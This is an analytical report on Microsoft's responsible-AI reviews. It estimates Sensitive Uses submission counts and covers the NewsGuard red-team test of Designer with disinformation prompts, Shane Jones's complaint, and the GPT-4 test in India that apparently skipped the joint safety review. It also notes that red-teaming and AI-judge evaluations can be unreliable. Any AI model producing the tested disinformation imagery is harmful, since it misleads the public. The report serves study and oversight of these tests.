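| Period | Sensitive Uses submissions | Generative AI release reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | About 600, by subtraction | No figure |
| 2023 | 300, nearly 70% generative | No figure |
| 2024 | No total, 77% generative | More than 1,300 |
| January to June 2025 | No figure | No figure |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450, over 30% agentic | Nearly 2,500, 30% agentic |

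In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted more than 900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. That leaves about 600 for the previous four years, or 150 a year, so the 2023 figure was about twice the earlier average. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases, or about 210, involved generative AI. The other 90 or so are fewer than the earlier yearly average, so generative AI probably accounts for the whole increase.

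Microsoft says the total had passed 1,900 by June 2026, with more than 450 submissions in the previous twelve months. Subtracting the 450 and the first 900 leaves about 550 for the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025, for which Microsoft gives no total. On these figures, submissions rose from 25 a month in 2023 to about 31 a month over those eighteen months and about 38 a month in the latest year.

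The estimate for the unreported period is the least certain. "More than 900" could mean 901 or 999, and the other totals are just as imprecise. If Microsoft rounded both running totals down to the nearest hundred and the latest year down to the nearest fifty, the true number for the eighteen months could be from about 400 to 650. If it was about 400, submissions would have fallen after 2023 before rising again. Microsoft published the first total in May 2024 without saying when the count ended, so some of those 900 submissions may date from early 2024.

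Without a total for 2024, the number of cases behind the 77 percent can only be estimated. If submissions arrived evenly over the eighteen months, about 370 came in 2024, and about 280 of those involved generative AI.

Release reviews grew by about 90 percent between 2024 and the year ending in June 2026, probably faster than Sensitive Uses submissions. The figure is for cases rather than products, and a team may submit the same product again when it switches to a newer model or adds a language. Part of the growth therefore comes from Microsoft updating its products more often.

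### Agents, custom projects and health

More than 30 percent of the latest Sensitive Uses cases, or at least 135, involved agents, computer use or autonomy in productivity software. Agents accounted for 30 percent of release reviews, or about 750 cases. The two shares are nearly the same, which is a little surprising. If agents were much more likely than other products to meet the triggers, they should make up a larger share of Sensitive Uses cases than of release reviews.

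Nearly 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases, again about 135, were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. Almost 21 percent of these custom projects (roughly 28) were in healthcare and life sciences, and 10 percent (13 or 14) were in financial services. Microsoft says it has invested in the employees who build custom systems, so some of these cases may have reached the reviewers because more employees knew to submit them.

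Health was already the largest field in 2024, when Microsoft reported that health and life science projects made up a growing share of submissions. Most were administrative or decision-support tools for medical staff, or educational tools for patients. Microsoft doesn't say how many there were. The later figure of 28 covers only custom projects, so readers can't tell from it whether the growth continued.

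Scientific research cases also increased in 2024. Microsoft gives the example of MatterGen, a generative AI tool for discovering materials that might be useful in batteries, magnets or fuel cells. Research tools are hard to review because their results can have many later applications, some harmful. The reviewers therefore usually work out in detail how someone could misuse the research, then design safeguards for both the research and any later release.

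### What the counts leave out

A rise in submissions could mean that Microsoft is building riskier products, or that its employees have become better at reporting risky ones. It doesn't show that the reviews made anything safer. Submissions can also range from a small trial for a single customer to an assistant with millions of users.

In the Sensitive Uses sections of its reports, Microsoft doesn't say how many cases reviewers refused, delayed or changed, how many submissions didn't meet any trigger, or how many reviewed products later caused harm. The 450 cases in the latest year could include many that reviewers dismissed quickly.

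The best-documented refusal still concerns the facial recognition system for traffic stops, which did not involve generative AI. All three generative AI products whose reviews Microsoft describes in detail reached customers. The reviewers may not be lenient, since fixing a product early is usually better than rejecting it later, and some teams may drop an idea before submitting it. It would help to know how often the reviewers imposed requirements that a team had not planned to meet.

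The closest figure for problems after release is the more than 11,000 submissions that Microsoft says its Security Response Center processed in 2025. Microsoft doesn't say how many of them concerned AI or products that had been through Sensitive Uses review.

### NewsGuard's test of Designer

NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Microsoft Designer, which generates images from written prompts. Microsoft arranged the test with NewsGuard and published the results in its 2024 report. The testers asked for images that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 33 (12 percent) contained problematic content.

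Microsoft responded by improving Designer's prompt blocking, content filters and system message. It then reran the prompts that had produced problematic images and reported that only 3.6 percent of the output was still problematic.

The 3.6 percent could be a share of the images from the repeated prompts, which would mean Microsoft fixed nearly all of the failures. It could also be a share of the original 275 images, in which case 10 images, or about 30 percent of the failures, remained. Microsoft's wording fits the first reading better, but the second is possible because 10 out of 275 rounds to 3.6 percent.

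Microsoft also ran the second test itself, using prompts it already knew had failed. A fresh set from NewsGuard would have better tested whether the new safeguards worked more generally. The results concern the product safeguards that a release review examines, but Microsoft's account of the test doesn't mention a Sensitive Uses review of Designer.

### The complaint about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, complained in 2024 about Copilot Designer, another image generator. Both products used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that Jones wrote in March to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. The commission confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further.

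Jones tested the tool for about three months in his own time. In his letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) wrote that harmless prompts sometimes produced sexualized images of women. He sent the board more than 200 images that concerned him. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least to warn users and raise its age rating. In an earlier internal post, he had acknowledged that the tool was fairly good at detecting scenes of widespread gun violence.

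Jones told O'Brien that the underlying problem was in DALL-E 3, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the issues. If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented more of the harmful images without a change to the model. That makes the complaint relevant to the release review, which is supposed to check the safeguards on the finished product.

Jones also criticized the Office of Responsible AI. He wrote that employees could report concerns to an email address that reached five people, but that they received no tracking number and he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people responsible for it. This criticism is serious because both the office that sets rules for products and the teams responsible for them need to know when the products fail.

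Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology, was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". The reply does not address his claims about the office's email address. Jones's letter does not mention Sensitive Uses review, so it cannot show whether the reviewers examined Copilot Designer or missed anything.

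Microsoft says that when it confirms a problem in one AI service, it now checks other services that use similar models. In its 2026 report, it also says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns and written incident response plans on 13 topics. Microsoft doesn't link these changes to Jones, but they address some of the weaknesses he described.

### The GPT-4 test in India

The dispute over an early test in India concerns the joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board. In June 2024 the NZ Herald carried a New York Times story in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board later learned of the test through reports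 that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this at the time, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. It is unclear what this predecessor was, because Microsoft had earlier dated the board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it reviewed.

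Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, before the 2023 launch. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said it had run in several markets for a year without complaints. But Semafor found that early users had complained on an online forum, where one wrote that the bot should be fixed or removed. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. The complaints don't show which model the chatbot was using.

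Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's account. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety committee's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell OpenAI's directors. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

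In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that Microsoft did not finish a required safety review before releasing an early ChatGPT model in India. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage, in which Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, says people had largely ignored the incident.

These accounts make it fairly likely that Microsoft bypassed the joint review, although they rely heavily on people from OpenAI. The review also seems to have depended on both companies respecting it, since the safety board apparently learned of the test only after it had begun. None of the accounts describes a Sensitive Uses review of the Indian test, so they don't show whether Microsoft's own reviewers knew about it.

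### More recent outside checks

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version gained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Microsoft, which helped develop the standard, says an independent body confirmed that the company had the framework and capabilities to manage the products' risks. The certificate is evidence about Microsoft's management processes, but it doesn't show how often Copilot gives a harmful answer or whether the Sensitive Uses reviewers make good decisions.

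Microsoft has also used more outside testers. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that specialize in general AI risks and red teaming. Another eight firms and government institutes contributed expertise on severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft has agreements that let experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test its models and systems. In describing this work, Microsoft doesn't disclose what the testers found or whether any finding delayed a release.

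Microsoft's own researchers reported that widely used red teaming measures, and tests in which one AI system grades another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Copilot Voice's tests used a language model as a judge, with people checking its decisions. Microsoft doesn't report how often those people disagreed with the model, a figure that would help readers judge how far to trust the results.
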